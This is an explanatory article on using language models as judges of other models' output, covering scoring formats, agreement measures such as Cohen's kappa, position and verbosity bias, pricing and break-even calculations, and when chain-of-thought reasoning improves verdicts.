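# Chain-of-thought, few-shot examples, cross-examination and third-party judges for LLM evaluators: what each adds and when it is worth its cost

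## What an LLM evaluator does, and how it is checked and priced

An LLM evaluator, or judge, is a large language model (LLM) that grades, compares or accepts the output of a model, usually another one. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, provide the training signal for new models, pick the best of several answers, and monitor a product's quality after release. The judge's final output, called its verdict, is a score, a preferred answer, or "correct" or "incorrect".

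The practice took its present form in 2023. Chatbots had begun to handle requests such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", which have no single right answer for a program to look up. Older automatic measures such as BLEU count the word sequences an answer shares with a reference text, so they help little when a good answer can take many forms. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of asking a strong model (then GPT-4) for the rating instead. The paper compared the model's verdicts with human votes on two new collections: MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots.

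LLM evaluators are attractive mostly because they are cheap. One run of the test in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needed 19,500 verdicts. A cheap commercial model delivers them for under $7 in less than an hour. Feng, Wang and colleagues estimate that human experts would take about 100 days and cost about $82,000. They extrapolated the human cost from per-token labelling rates, but even if it is ten times too high, the experts would still cost more than 1,000 times as much as the model.

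### One call, from prompt to verdict

A judge call is one request to a model. The default template of Zheng and colleagues begins with instructions to act as an impartial judge, to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order, length and names of the answers. The instructions also require the reply to give a short explanation, then A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. The user's question comes next, then the two answers, with markers showing where each begins and ends. A small program then finds the bracketed letter in the model's reply and records it as the verdict.

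One of the paper's examples asks for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The first answer is $115 and the second is $295. GPT-4, as judge, correctly worked out subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and chose the second answer. The right total is $280, which GPT-4 found when given the question alone. The prompt was complete and the verdict was readable, but the wrong answer shown to the judge had misled it.

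An even simpler call asks only for the choice, with no explanation. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "vanilla" judge. Very small models sometimes fail to give a readable verdict even then. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) limited judges to ten tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and got a readable verdict from a one-billion-parameter Llama model 94% of the time. Most of the larger models tested managed practically 100%.

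### Formats, reference answers and rubrics

The bookshop call compares two answers. A judge can also score one answer on its own, typically from 1 to 10. Scoring is much cheaper when there are many candidates. Six answers take six scoring calls, while comparing every pair takes 15 calls, or 30 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. But scores can miss a small difference between two good answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes.

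Scoring answers and comparing them directly can lead the same judge to different preferences, so the two formats are not interchangeable. Feng and colleagues measured how often the preferences matched. For GPT-5-Chat, the most coherent judge in their test, they matched 78% of the time when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 42% when a single model had written all of them.

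A third format gives the judge a trusted answer to compare with, called a reference answer. With "$280" in the prompt, the judge can grade the bookshop question by comparing two numbers. Zheng and colleagues tested this format on ten maths questions, each judged in both orders. Supplying a reference cut wrong verdicts from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, even though GPT-4 had written each reference itself in a separate call. In the strictest version, which Laddha and colleagues use, the judge receives the question, the reference and one answer, and returns only "correct" or "incorrect".

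A rubric is a written list of the criteria the judge should use, and it can accompany any of these formats. It may be a sentence naming a few qualities or a checklist of yes/no points like the one in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test built from Brazilian university entrance exams.

Naming the criteria doesn't settle how much each one counts. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 individual qualities. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a stable opinion rated the first more insightful. They agreed on these differences but weighed them differently. Agreement varied by quality. When two judges picked different overall winners, they still agreed on which answer was less harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which had the correct final answer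 only 66% of the time.

### Accuracy against known labels

The most direct test of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match labels fixed in advance. Two datasets are used very often.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. There are 358 ordinary chat prompts and 456 harder ones, many of them written to fool judges. Another 740 test safety, where the right response is sometimes a refusal and sometimes an answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous. The remaining 1,431 test reasoning by pairing working code with buggy code and correct maths solutions with faulty ones. The dataset was made for reward models, which output only a quality score, but it works equally well for judges.

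JudgeBench is smaller and harder. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. Since one model wrote both answers, style offers few clues to which is correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random on every call would score about 25%.

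GPT-4o scored 56.6% on JudgeBench. The best judge in the paper, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 80.9%. It is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem before answering. Judges have improved a great deal since. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in spring 2026 and measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Its scoring is more lenient (GPT-4o gets 66.7% under it), but that explains only a small part of the rise.

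RewardBench no longer separates good judges from one another. Fifteen of the 21 judges score above 90% on it, compared with three on JudgeBench. A good rank on one dataset also does not carry over to the next. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench.

### Agreement with people, and Cohen's kappa

When no answer is objectively right, researchers compare the judge's verdicts with people's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 in the 2023 study agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, those figures drop to 66% and 63%.

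How often an LLM evaluator agrees with people depends a lot on which people it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found a median agreement with experts of 83% across 13 studies. In one study it covers, the same judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Raw agreement also flatters a judge when one verdict is common. Suppose a person marks 80 of 100 answers correct. A judge that marks everything correct, without reading anything, agrees with that person 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

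κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose another judge also marks 80 answers correct and 20 wrong, and agrees with the person on 90 of the 100. By chance, both would mark an answer correct in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, compared with 0 for the judge that marks everything correct and 1 for perfect agreement.

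Real judges get similar results. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge agreed with two human graders on 89.5% and 87% of rubric points, for kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. The two graders agreed with each other on 94.5%, for a kappa of 0.82. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which had people and models check answers against a reference, measured a kappa of 0.80 between people. A judge's kappa should be compared with the kappa between people, since they don't reach 1 either.

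Kappa is also easy to misread. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement on two evenly split labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The 85% figure excludes ties. The 2023 figures that include them (66% agreement, 33% expected by chance) give a kappa of 0.49, so ties probably explain much of the difference.

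Kappa can also mislead when a label is rare, so it is hard to interpret without the label counts. If a person and a judge each flag two bad cases in 100, but different ones, they agree on 96% of cases and kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, had this problem with violations that rarely occurred.

For scores on a scale, researchers often report a rank correlation instead, which measures how closely the judge's ordering of the answers matches people's ordering.

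### Position bias and verbosity bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. The standard check is to swap the two answers and ask again, since a sound judge should prefer the same answer both times. In a 2023 test by Zheng and colleagues, which deliberately used near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of pairs and Claude-v1 on 24%.

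How close the answers are in quality still matters most. On JudgeBench, where one answer is wrong, swapping the order of the answers changes 9.7% of GPT-5.6's verdicts with thinking off and 1.4% with it on, according to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026). On pairs of summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) when the judge had to name a winner. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs with a clear gap in quality and on 25% of close ones. People were inconsistent on 33% of the close pairs, but different people judged the two orders, so that number includes ordinary disagreement.

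A judge can have a high flip rate without a net tilt towards either position. Norman and colleagues measure tilt as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the first position. It ranges from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro still flips on a quarter of close pairs, but its errors in the two directions cancel. Asking the same question again in the same order reveals neither flips nor tilt. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated their verdicts almost perfectly, yet they were the most tilted of the 21 judges.

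The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and call it a tie if the results conflict, which doubles the number of calls. Scoring one answer at a time does not fully avoid the problem, because the order in which a rubric lists its possible scores can also affect the result. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) counters this by rotating the list so that every score appears equally often in each position.

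Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Studies disagree on whether LLM judges still favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and concluded that the bias has largely faded. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested padded answers again and found a strong preference for them in Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost none in GPT-4o, and a mild preference for the shorter answer in Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among Norman and colleagues' 21 judges. The padding test is better evidence because it changes the length but not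 the content.

These measurements hold only for the model version they were made on. Most judges run behind a provider's interface, and the provider can change the model without notice, as Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted*. A falling score may then mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. To detect a change in the judge, Li has it repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items and checks whether those scores move.

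### Price and waiting time

Providers charge by the token, with separate prices for what a model reads and what it writes. The bill is therefore

cost = number of verdicts × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

A typical call in Li's set-up has about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output. With a judge priced at $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.0012 and the output $0.00036, so a verdict costs $0.00156, the same as Li's figure for a strong judge. Li's cheap judge costs $0.000195 per verdict, an eighth as much. A million verdicts cost $1,560 with the strong judge and $195 with the cheap one.

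When the reply is this short, input makes up most of the cost. If the judge writes 500 tokens of reasoning before the same verdict, output makes up most of it instead, and the call costs $0.00756, nearly five times as much. A million such verdicts cost $7,560. Providers usually bill reasoning as output even when they hide it from the user.

Latency, the wait for a verdict, has to be considered separately from price. Running many calls at once finishes a large batch sooner, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a user whose answer is held until the judge finishes. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, timed several judges whose fees ranged from $0.044 to $12.18 per 1,000 verdicts. The median wait was 0.15 seconds for JEV, 0.55 for GPT-4.1 mini and 1.89 for GPT-6. JEV is a decision model, which returns probabilities over the permitted verdicts and writes no text. A live service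 also has to plan for the slowest 5% of calls, which took at least 0.24 seconds with JEV and 3.86 with GPT-6.

Developers try to make verdicts more reliable with four main additions, and each one raises a different part of the bill:

- Chain-of-thought has the judge write out its reasoning before the verdict. It raises output tokens, and latency with them.
- Few-shot examples are already graded cases placed in the prompt, and they raise input tokens. Three of them made each call four times as expensive for Zheng and colleagues.
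- Cross-examination puts questions to the model that gave the answer and looks for contradictions; a related method has a critic argue for or against the answer before the judge decides. Both raise the number of calls per verdict, and input tokens as well, because each later call has to include what came before.
- A third-party judge neither wrote the answer nor is related to the model that did, which guards against self-preference, a judge's extra support for its own output. Replacing one judge with another changes only the two prices, whereas adding judges to form a panel multiplies the number of calls.

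## When a more accurate verdict is worth its price

Whether an addition to an evaluator is worth its cost depends on how much a wrong verdict costs the people who rely on it. A wrong verdict on a stored chat log may cost nothing, while one that lets a faulty medical note through may cost hundreds of dollars.

### Break-even loss

An addition pays when the errors it removes, times the loss from each error, exceed its extra price. The loss at which the two sides are equal is the break-even loss:

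break-even loss = extra cost per verdict ÷ gain in accuracy

The addition is worth having only if a wrong verdict costs more than this.

By Li and colleagues' figures, GPT-6 costs about $12.14 more per 1,000 verdicts than the decision model JEV. On 4,850 items from three public benchmarks, it was 1.7 points more accurate, or 17 fewer errors per 1,000 verdicts. GPT-6 is therefore worth the extra cost if the average error would lose more than about 71 cents. On 570 harder pairs, it was 14 points more accurate, or 140 fewer errors per 1,000, which lowers that threshold to about 9 cents.

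These results are approximate because the fees come from a separate sample of 120 items and GPT-6's cost varies with the material. GPT-6 averaged $7.60 per 1,000 verdicts on the 4,850 items and $16.60 on the harder pairs. With those fees, the break-even losses are about 44 and 12 cents. All four break-even losses are small compared with the cost of human time. A mistake that takes someone paid $30 an hour five minutes to fix costs $2.50.

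The gain in accuracy is usually less certain than the price. On HaluEval, which tests whether answers agree with supplied evidence, GPT-6 led by 1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.9. At $12.14 per 1,000 verdicts, the upgrade breaks even if each error costs somewhere between 64 cents and $4. On ordinary preference pairs the two judges tied, so the upgrade would not pay for itself there, however much an error cost.

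An addition should be compared with the best alternative at a similar price, which is often a different model. Moving from JEV to GPT-5.6 breaks even at about 22 cents. Moving from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 doubles the cost, and GPT-6 was 1.1 points less accurate on the 4,850 items.

### What an error costs

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, measure the loss from one mistake by its "price of error", the most a user would pay to avoid it. For medical diagnosis, they estimate this price from malpractice claims. A claim costs about $500,000, and they estimate that about 1 in 1,500 diagnostic errors leads to one, which gives $333 per error. This counts only the doctor's legal exposure, not the harm to the patient, so it is better treated as a lower bound.

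GPT-6's median verdict takes 1.74 seconds longer than JEV's. If someone is waiting for it and their time is worth $1 a minute, the delay adds 2.9 cents per verdict, more than twice the extra fee. A wrong verdict would then have to cost about $2.40, instead of 71 cents, for a 1.7-point gain in accuracy to break even. In an overnight batch, where no one is waiting, the figure stays at 71 cents.

Zellinger and Thomson compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on hard maths questions and found that the reasoning models were worth their higher fees once a mistake cost more than a small sum, which the paper gives as $0.01 in its abstract and $0.20 in its results. They advise using the strongest model available for work that people would otherwise do. That advice only partly applies to judges, because a wrong verdict does harm only if someone acts on it, and judges are least reliable on pairs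 of similar quality, where picking the worse answer often does little damage. The formula should therefore use the average loss from the errors that the addition would remove.

### High-volume and high-stakes

Volume and stakes are separate scales, though people often use "high-volume" and "high-stakes" as opposites. An evaluation is high-volume when the extra cost per verdict, multiplied by the number of verdicts, is a large part of the budget. It is high-stakes when one wrong verdict costs far more than the break-even loss of the available additions.

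The number of verdicts doesn't by itself change the break-even loss, because the total fee and the number of avoided errors grow in proportion to it. It still matters because a large volume can exceed the budget even when each verdict is worth its fee, and because it spreads one-off costs. A rubric that takes $2,000 of expert time to write and test adds $2 per verdict over 1,000 verdicts, but only 0.2 cents per verdict over a million.

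By these definitions, a judge that supplies the reward for training another model has both high volume and high stakes, provided that the loss is worked out for the whole pattern of errors and then divided among them. The volume is high because, with a million verdicts, the step from JEV to GPT-6 costs about $12,000. One random mistake among a million hardly affects the trained model, but if the judge makes the same mistake whenever an answer has a certain feature, training will teach the model to produce that feature. Suppose such a flaw affects 50,000 verdicts and spoils a run that costs $500,000 to repeat. Each wrong verdict then costs $10, many times the break-even losses above.

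### Single verdicts and averages

Some users act on each verdict, for example by blocking an answer or sending it to a customer. Others only want an average, such as the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so a judge that is often wrong can still give a good estimate.

How well the errors cancel depends on two properties of the judge, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses to correct its average. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The judge's average tends towards

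reported accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Take a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If the evaluated model is right 80% of the time, the judge wrongly rejects 4% of all answers and wrongly accepts another 4%, and reports exactly 80%. If the model is right only 70% of the time, the judge reports 72.5%. More answers shrink the random part of the error but leave the extra 2.5 points in place:

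| Answers judged | 95% margin of random error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | +2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | +2.5 points |

The bias hardly matters with 100 answers, but with 10,000 it is nearly three times the margin of error, so the evaluation produces a precise but wrong figure.

A bias can be harmless if the aim is only to rank models. The same judge reports 87.5% for a model that is right 90% of the time. The true gap of 20 points between the two models shrinks to 15 in the judge's scores, but the order is correct. This holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

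Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where two judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but both judges put it about 12 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Judging more questions would only have narrowed the intervals around the wrong result.

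The usual remedy is to have people label a sample, measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on it, and solve the equation above for the true accuracy. For the judge in the table, this corrects 72.5% to the true 70%. In Fiedler's biology test, applying one set of measured error rates to both models made the estimated gap less accurate, moving it to between −22 and −33 points. A method that used separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma about 14 points ahead, roughly three times the true gap. The judges were too inaccurate for statistical correction to fix, and the money would have been better spent on a more accurate judge.

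### When the two kinds of error cost different amounts

Accuracy counts a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad. A company that screens answers before customers see them may lose $10 when a false claim gets through, but only a few cents when the judge blocks a good answer and the chatbot has to try again. The value of an addition is then

false acceptances removed × loss from each + false rejections removed × loss from each

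On HaluEval, GPT-6 accepted more of the correct answers than JEV (97.1% against 94.4%) but caught slightly fewer of the false ones (79.6% against 80.1%). Half of the answers are correct, so per 1,000 verdicts, upgrading from JEV to GPT-6 removes 13.5 false rejections and adds 2.5 false acceptances. If a false acceptance is more than 5.4 times as harmful as a false rejection, the upgrade does net harm even before its fee. The exact ratio is unreliable, because the half-point difference in catching false answers is small enough to be chance and some HaluEval labels are wrong. Still, the measured gain is in false rejections, so a user who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances has little reason to pay for the upgrade.

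When a judge returns a probability, its user can also trade one kind of error for the other at no extra cost. Accepting an answer is the cheaper choice only when its probability of being correct exceeds

loss from a false acceptance ÷ (loss from a false acceptance + loss from a false rejection)

If accepting a wrong answer loses $9 and rejecting a correct one loses $1, the judge should accept only answers it rates at least 90% likely to be correct. This threshold works as long as the judge's probabilities are roughly accurate on the user's own material.

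### Other uses of the same money

1,000 GPT-6 verdicts cost as much as about 277,000 from JEV. Judging more answers reduces the random error in an estimated average, until bias dominates, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide on 1,000 particular answers. The evaluated model also has to write the extra answers, which may well cost more than judging them.

Another option is to repeat the call on the same answer, since many judges' scores vary from one call to the next. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give more repeats to the answers whose scores vary most. They score every answer several times to estimate its variance, then send each further call to the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far. An answer with four times the score variance of another ends up with roughly four times as many calls.

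Allocating calls according to the estimated variance of each answer's scores was tested in a simulation with 1,000 answers, two small judge models and four qualities such as helpfulness. For the same number of calls, this method always gave a smaller error on the worst-estimated answer than an equal split. With 50,000 calls, it did better than an equal split of 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and somewhat worse in the other four. Even 50,000 calls is 50 per answer, about 20 of which are used to estimate the variances, so the method suits users who already repeat calls many times.

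Repeated calls on the same answer help with single scores far more than with averages. If the number of calls is fixed and new answers are free, one call on each of 1,000 answers always gives a more precise average than ten calls on each of 100, because it also evens out the differences between answers. Repeats don't reduce bias. Saha and colleagues assume that a judge's scores scatter around the true score, but a judge that overrates long answers will do so every time. Some judges also barely vary. For example, JEV's decision never changed on the 96 requests that Li and colleagues repeated.

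Asking several different models only partly corrects for bias, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges. So for most single decisions, money is better spent first on a more accurate judge than on more calls to a weak one.

### How far judges can replace human labels

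Human labels avoid an LLM judge's bias, but they are expensive. Saha and colleagues use illustrative prices of $5 for a human judgment and $0.01 for a model's, a ratio of 500 to 1. A common compromise is to have the judge grade a large sample and people label a small random part of it. The average difference between the human and machine verdicts on that part is then used to correct the judge's overall average.

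Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what this can save. If the judge is no more accurate at grading than the evaluated model is at the task, no unbiased method can reduce the human labels needed by more than half, however many machine verdicts it uses. The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true labels:

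value of each human label, relative to human labels alone ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

They show that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 under these conditions, so each human label does the work of at most two.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge properly grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 90 of the 900 correct ones. Half of its rejections are mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how often the model fails. Here ρ² is 0.39, and each human label counts for as much as 1.64 labels without the judge. If both rates were 98%, the judge would reject 98 wrong answers and only 18 correct ones, and each label would count for about 5.2.

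The proof assumes that verdicts are yes/no, that people label a random sample of items, and that the correction is unbiased whatever pattern the judge's errors follow. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. That upper limit fails when the evaluated model is weak, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it can be when the judge has a reference answer.

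In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge exam, and on MT-Bench, the value of a label stayed below two even for some judges that were stronger than the model they graded. The one exception was when judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little. The limit depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades. Judges have improved greatly since 2024, but the models they grade have improved too.

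A saving of less than half can still be worth having. At the illustrative prices, 1,000 human labels cost $5,000. About 630 human labels and 10,000 verdicts from the example's 90% judge give an equally precise estimate for roughly $3,300, of which the judge accounts for about $100.

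## Chain-of-thought: reasoning before the verdict

Asking a judge to reason before it decides is usually the easiest improvement to try. It requires only a changed instruction or setting and more output tokens, with no new model, graded examples or second judge. Whether it makes verdicts more accurate depends on what the judge has to do to reach them and on which technique is used, since "chain-of-thought" refers to several.

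### Five techniques with one name

Researchers use the term for at least five things:

- Reasoning first: the prompt asks for an explanation and then a verdict, as the default template of Zheng and colleagues does.
- Explaining afterwards: the judge gives its verdict and then justifies it.
- Steps written in advance: in G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues published in 2023, a model reads the task and a criterion such as coherence and writes a list of evaluation steps. The same list then goes into the prompt for every text. It describes how to grade in general and contains nothing about the text at hand.
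- Prescribed structure: the prompt fixes what the reasoning must contain. GEMBA-MQM, a prompt for grading translations, has the judge list each error with its type and severity and then score the translation on that basis.
- Built-in reasoning: the reasoning that many current models do before any reply. Users can often switch this off or set a level of effort.

A reasoning model given a "first explain, then decide" prompt reasons twice, first in its built-in reasoning and again in the explanation the user reads.

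### How reasoning can change a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, so any reasoning a judge writes before its verdict becomes part of its input. For example, a judge that has written "7 + 1 = 8" can compare the 8 with the answer it is grading, whereas a judge that may write only one letter has to do the whole sum internally first.

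An explanation written after the verdict cannot change it. It may help people find mistakes, but it costs as much as the same text placed before the verdict, so there is rarely a good reason to put it last. Steps written in advance work much like a rubric, listing what the judge should look for, and they add input tokens instead of the more expensive output tokens. A prescribed structure can keep the judge from skipping a check, but it may also lead the judge to overlook a flaw that the structure doesn't cover.

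Reasoning can also hide how unsure a judge is. Suppose a judge that answers immediately gives a 50% probability to a score of 3 and 50% to a score of 4. A program can record the weighted average, 3.5, as G-Eval does. If the judge first writes a paragraph that ends by calling the text good, it may give 4 a probability of 98%. A second run might produce a 3 just as confidently, so the user now needs several runs to see the uncertainty. A rule such as "accept only above 90%" also becomes less useful when nearly every verdict has a probability close to 100%.

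The written explanation need not cause the verdict, because a judge may lean towards one answer from the start and then write an argument for it. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compared two answers that counted the factors of 7 in 50! (the product of the whole numbers up to 50). The correct count is 8, one for each of the seven multiples of 7 plus an extra one because 49 is 7 × 7. The judge noted that the second answer had miscounted the contribution of 49, which should have decided the comparison against it, but chose that answer because its explanations were more detailed.

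A sensible explanation is weak evidence that the judge checked anything. A better test is to change the reasoning, for example by inserting an error, and see whether the verdict changes.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Zhang and colleagues tested three Qwen3 models on JudgeBench, RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2. Qwen3 has a setting that turns its built-in reasoning on or off, so the comparison holds the model's size and training constant. In each case the judge saw two answers and picked the better one. Average accuracy rose for all three models:

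| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Tokens used, on ÷ off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 |
| 4 billion | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 |
| 8 billion | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 |

The token ratios come from a run in which reasoning was optional, but each model reasoned on more than 99.5% of the pairs.

Even with reasoning off, the model is prompted to write a short explanation before its verdict. The experiment therefore measures what long, built-in reasoning adds to that explanation, and doesn't compare either with a verdict given with no reasoning or explanation.

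The largest gains per token were in maths and coding. Safety and knowledge questions gained little, and results on some got worse. The average gain therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Maths and code make up 48% of RewardBench, while half of the JudgeBench pairs in this study test knowledge. A company that mostly screens answers for safety will probably see smaller gains than the table shows.

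Zhang and colleagues also read individual cases and found that reasoning helped when the verdict required a check. On a question about the factors of 7, the judge with reasoning on worked out that 7 + 1 = 8 and chose the right answer. Reasoning was redundant when one answer had an obvious flaw. For example, when one answer gave iron oxide as the reason Mars looks red and the other gave copper oxide, the judge chose iron oxide with reasoning on or off.

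Reasoning did harm when it introduced irrelevant considerations. One pair of answers responded to a multiple-choice question involving a test of a patient's sense of vibration. With reasoning on, the judge concluded that the question was really about the choice of tuning fork, marked down the answer that had picked another option, and got the pair wrong. With reasoning off, it chose correctly, but on the grounds that the answer was more detailed, the same reason it had given for its wrong verdict on the factors of 7.

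These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each pattern is. But they suggest that reasoning helps only on pairs where it corrects a wrong verdict. Such pairs become rarer as models grow, because larger models already judge better without reasoning than smaller ones do. Zhang and colleagues then train a router that turns reasoning on only for some pairs.

Stronger models can benefit too. GPT-5.6's verdicts on JudgeBench depend far less on the order of the answers when thinking is on.

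### Judges that already have the correct answer

For maths, Laddha and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. They gave 16 small judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a limit of either 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, or 8,192, enough for several pages of reasoning. For each limit, the test set was 64,824 solutions, one from each of two models for each of 32,412 problems from eight tests. One of those two models was also a judge. The comparison covers 13 of the judges, because the other three always reason and would use up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict.

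On maths, the one-word verdict was more accurate for eight of the 13 judges. On general tasks, the long one was more accurate for eight of the 13. The individual results vary a great deal, as these five judges show (accuracy in %, with 10 tokens → with up to 8,192):

| Judge | GSM-Plus (maths) | MATH (maths) | HellaSwag (general) | WinoGrande (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 97.0 → 90.3 | 92.1 → 91.9 | 79.5 → 79.2 | 93.9 → 92.7 |
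| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 93.4 → 89.7 | 91.1 → 89.4 | 76.0 → 73.8 | 91.6 → 75.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 97.2 → 94.5 | 93.1 → 90.9 | 55.4 → 75.7 | 64.4 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 97.7 → 91.6 | 93.8 → 92.7 | 76.6 → 79.4 | 71.4 → 94.6 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 72.1 → 84.0 | 65.5 → 81.1 | 56.5 → 62.7 | 72.8 → 80.4 |

GSM-Plus contains school maths problems with altered numbers or wording, and MATH contains competition problems. HellaSwag tests whether a model can identify the most plausible continuation of a text, and WinoGrande tests whether it can identify what a pronoun refers to.

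The effect of reasoning varied with the judge's size, which the count of eight out of 13 does not show. All four judges with fewer than three billion parameters did better on maths with reasoning, while most of the larger ones did worse.

A single test, GSM-Plus, also accounts for most of the overall lead of one-word verdicts. Averaged over all items, the three judges that were best with 10 tokens (Phi-4 and the 14- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3) lost 2.4, 1.6 and 1.5 points when they reasoned. GSM-Plus supplies a third of the items but over nine-tenths of each judge's loss. On the other maths tests, these judges lost between 0.2 and 2.4 points. The sample is large enough to rule out chance for most of these differences, but the evidence that reasoning hurts on maths comes largely from GSM-Plus.

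Laddha and colleagues examined the errors of a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge whose score on GSM-Plus fell from 96.0% to 85.5%. Its new mistakes were concentrated on solutions with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The judge went through the working, rated each step plausible and failed to account for the wrong result, although the prompt limited the evaluation to the final answer. This resembles GPT-4's mistake on the bookshop question. The failure is a serious concern for anyone who mainly wants to avoid false acceptances.

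Long reasoning can also make a judge more sensitive to the tone of its instructions. Laddha and colleagues put six different personas in the prompt, such as a strict academic reviewer and a lenient teacher. For the small Phi-4-mini, accuracy varied across the personas by 1.1 points with one-word verdicts and by 11.7 with reasoning. The strict reviewer persona lowered accuracy the most and led the judge to doubt correct answers. But reasoning narrowed the spread for two of the five judges tested, including Llama 3.1 8B, so this risk is worth checking for but does not apply to every judge.

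### Reading off a verdict and deriving one

The judges in the two studies had different tasks. Laddha and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, along with a worked solution for maths problems where the dataset had one. The judge could reach a verdict by comparing two numbers, and reasoning mostly gave it more chances to make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues gave their judges two competing answers and no reference answer, so the judges had to work out the verdict themselves, which for a maths problem means doing at least some of the maths.

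This explains the conflict over maths well, and it fits the large benefit Zheng and colleagues found from giving a maths judge a reference answer. But it isn't the whole explanation, because some judges with a reference answer still gain from reasoning and some without one don't.

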